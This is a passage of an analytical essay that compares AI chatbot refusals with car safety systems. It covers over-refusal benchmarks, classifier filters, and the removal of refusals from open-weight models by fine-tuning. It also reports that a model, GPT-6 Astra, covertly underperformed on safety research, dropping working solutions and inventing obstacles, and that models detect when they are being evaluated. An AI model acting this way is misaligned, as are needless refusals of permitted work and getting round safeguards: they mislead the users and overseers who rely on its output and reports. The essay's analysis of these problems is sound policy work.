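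A bigger problem is that the simulations assume the AI already knows what the human intends. Bringsjord and colleagues list the human's intentions among the things the AI must be able to know, and the program starts from premises that include them. The proof is easy once those intentions are supplied, but the vehicle designs failed at finding out what someone intends.

The default also matters. In the first simulation, the gun stays locked unless the program can prove that an exception applies, so a woman defending herself against an intruder would depend on the AI having enough evidence of the intruder. The fleeing driver has the same problem. Three seconds would also be far too long for a brake.

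They reply to two practical objections. The first is that criminals would buy guns from makers who leave the AI out. They suggest that AI elsewhere in a city full of sensors could notice armed people on their way to an attack. This may be true, but it replaces controls on the gun with surveillance of everyone. The second objection is that hackers could tamper with the controls. They would build the controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though they accept that the problem needs a longer discussion.

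They also write that AI could "today" shut down a car with a drunk driver. Five years later, NHTSA still had no suitable detector.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless, so even a low error rate produces many wrong refusals, just as it would produce many needless stops in automatic braking. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help a programmer "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

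*OR-Bench*, by Cui and colleagues (2025), measures how often language models refuse harmless requests. They used language models to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models to check the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and they added 600 harmful prompts as a control. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the harmful requests also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. A model may therefore score well on safety because it refuses many requests, including harmless ones.

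Prompts written to look suspicious show which models refuse too readily, but not how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. To measure that, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tested its filters on real conversations. The filters mainly block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by human testers to get past it, but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

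A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens every exchange with a filter that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. It refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

This progress suggests that the trade-off between missed attacks and wrong refusals is not fixed. But both results come from the company that sells the product, and both concern a narrow set of topics, whereas a filter for violence in general would have to cover a much vaguer category.

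At 100 million exchanges a day, a chatbot refusal rate of one in 2,000 means 50,000 refusals, nearly all of them presumably wrong. That rate would be far too high for an anti-ramming brake that nobody could override, which needed about one error in 100 million ambiguous situations. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because most chatbot exchanges are not ambiguous, but the gap is enormous. The higher rate is tolerable for chatbots because a wrong refusal does so little harm.

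### Refusals that users can remove

A company that runs a model on its own computers controls the model's refusals and filters. Users can rephrase a request or try to trick the model, but they cannot switch off the filters. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and alter them. Further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse, and users can leave out any filter that runs as separate software.

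Users can remove refusal from an open-weight model, just as drivers can override an automatic brake, so it restrains only people who leave it in place. It may still be worth having, because most users never alter a model.

The comparison makes open-weight models look slightly safer than they are. A driver who overrides automatic emergency braking does so for a few seconds, in one car, and usually because the system is wrong. Owners who disconnected the seat-belt interlocks on 1974 cars had to do it one car at a time. Removing a model's refusals is permanent, and the person who does it can share the altered copy with anyone.

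Regulators have recognised the problem but not solved it. The European Commission's code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts at retraining, and suggests initially withholding a model's parameters. The EU's ban on intimate images takes account of how a company distributes its system, and calls for safeguards that resist circumvention "without significant technical modification". This wording seems to excuse a developer if someone else has substantially rebuilt its model.

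Under Adam's Law, children may by default chat for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, which allows a setting that doesn't suit the child to be corrected without giving the child an override. Cars have no real counterpart to the parent, except perhaps the fleet manager who sets a truck's geofence.

### What would a type-approval test measure?

The UN's standard for automatic emergency braking describes its test scenarios so precisely that an engineer in any country can repeat them. Harmful requests to AI systems have no such standard form. A user can write one in any language, put it inside a story, or send it in pieces over an afternoon.

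A type-approval test for refusal would have to measure at least four things:

1. How often the model refuses harmful requests that its developer has not seen before.
2. How often it refuses harmless requests that resemble them.
3. How long a skilled tester needs to get a harmful answer anyway.
4. Whether the refusals hold up in long conversations.

The second measurement is essential because a model that refused everything would pass the other three. Adam's Law reflects the fourth problem, since it allows chatbots for older teenagers to remember past conversations by default only if the operator has effective controls to prevent safety measures from degrading.

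AI models are much easier than cars to test in large numbers. If a model received three million harmless requests and wrongly refused none, that would show with 95% confidence that its rate of wrong refusals was below one in a million. Nobody could run that many tests on a track, but anyone with enough money could run them on computers. The result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, and somebody would have to decide which requests were harmless.

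Refusal of harmful requests is harder to test, because attackers adapt. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system protected by its filters, and four participants got through all eight stages. A score against a fixed set of attacks poorly predicts how a system will hold up against a patient person. The EU's idea of a "reproducible" outcome may be a better basis for a test. An inspector tries to get the forbidden result, and if he can do so repeatedly with ordinary effort, the safeguards are inadequate.

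Public tests also lose their value once developers train on them. Adam's Law requires a company that evaluates its chatbot only on public benchmarks to justify that choice. Secret tests help, but a model may detect that even those are tests. The newsletter Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can often detect when it is being evaluated, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its own results less useful.

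Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could eventually find both the code and the people responsible. An AI model can learn in training to behave properly only when it detects a test, without anyone having intended it.

Approval would also go out of date quickly, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a car model stays much the same for years. The EU code therefore has companies update their reports before a materially changed model goes on the market, and at least every six months for their most capable models if these have changed. GovBuddy's text of Adam's Law similarly requires a new risk assessment before a substantial modification. Both are more like continuous monitoring than a certificate.

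### The cost of a wrong refusal

Automatic braking that stops a vehicle by mistake can injure someone, while a person wrongly refused by a chatbot is usually just annoyed and rephrases the question or looks elsewhere. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it justifies making chatbots refuse much more readily than automatic brakes stop a vehicle.

A model also has more options than an automatic brake, which can slow the vehicle gently or sound a horn but can't check with the driver in the second it has. A model can ask what the user wants the information for, or give only the safe part of an answer. SB 243 makes one alternative to bare refusal mandatory by requiring a chatbot's operator to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Adam's Law explicitly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which guards against refusals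 that would leave a frightened child without help.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in AI systems than in cars. If a filter refuses harmless requests, its developer can correct it for every user within hours. Cars can get software updates too, but Hyundai needed months just to reproduce its braking fault.

Still, some wrong refusals are serious. A nurse may need to know a dose quickly, and a security engineer may need help with an attack that is already under way. Wrong refusals also do more harm when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with access to other software. If it refuses halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, it may leave them unusable, like a car that stops on a level crossing. An agent should refuse before it starts, if it can, or stop at a point where a human can take over.

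### Refusing openly

Users can limit the damage from a refusal only if they know the system has refused. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and make up obstacles.

OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was to make AI safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with signs that Astra had ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and OpenAI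 could not identify the exact cause.

A user can object to a refusal, explain the request or go elsewhere, but a user who is secretly given worse work will probably conclude that the task was too hard, and may rely on the result. The Amok Safety Lock has faults, but it does sound the horn when it takes over. A car that secretly lengthened its braking distance for drivers it was programmed to reject would be far more dangerous than one that wouldn't start for them.

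Current rules hardly address whether AI systems must refuse openly. The European Commission's code even gives training a model to "provide unhelpful responses" as an example of a safeguard, alongside training it to refuse. This may be justified when someone is trying to build a weapon, since he would learn from an open refusal that he needs to try another way. But it would be a bad general practice, because filters and models often misjudge people, and an innocent user can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about. A requirement to refuse openly would also be easier to write than a list of everything a model must refuse, although OpenAI's experience suggests that it would be hard to enforce.
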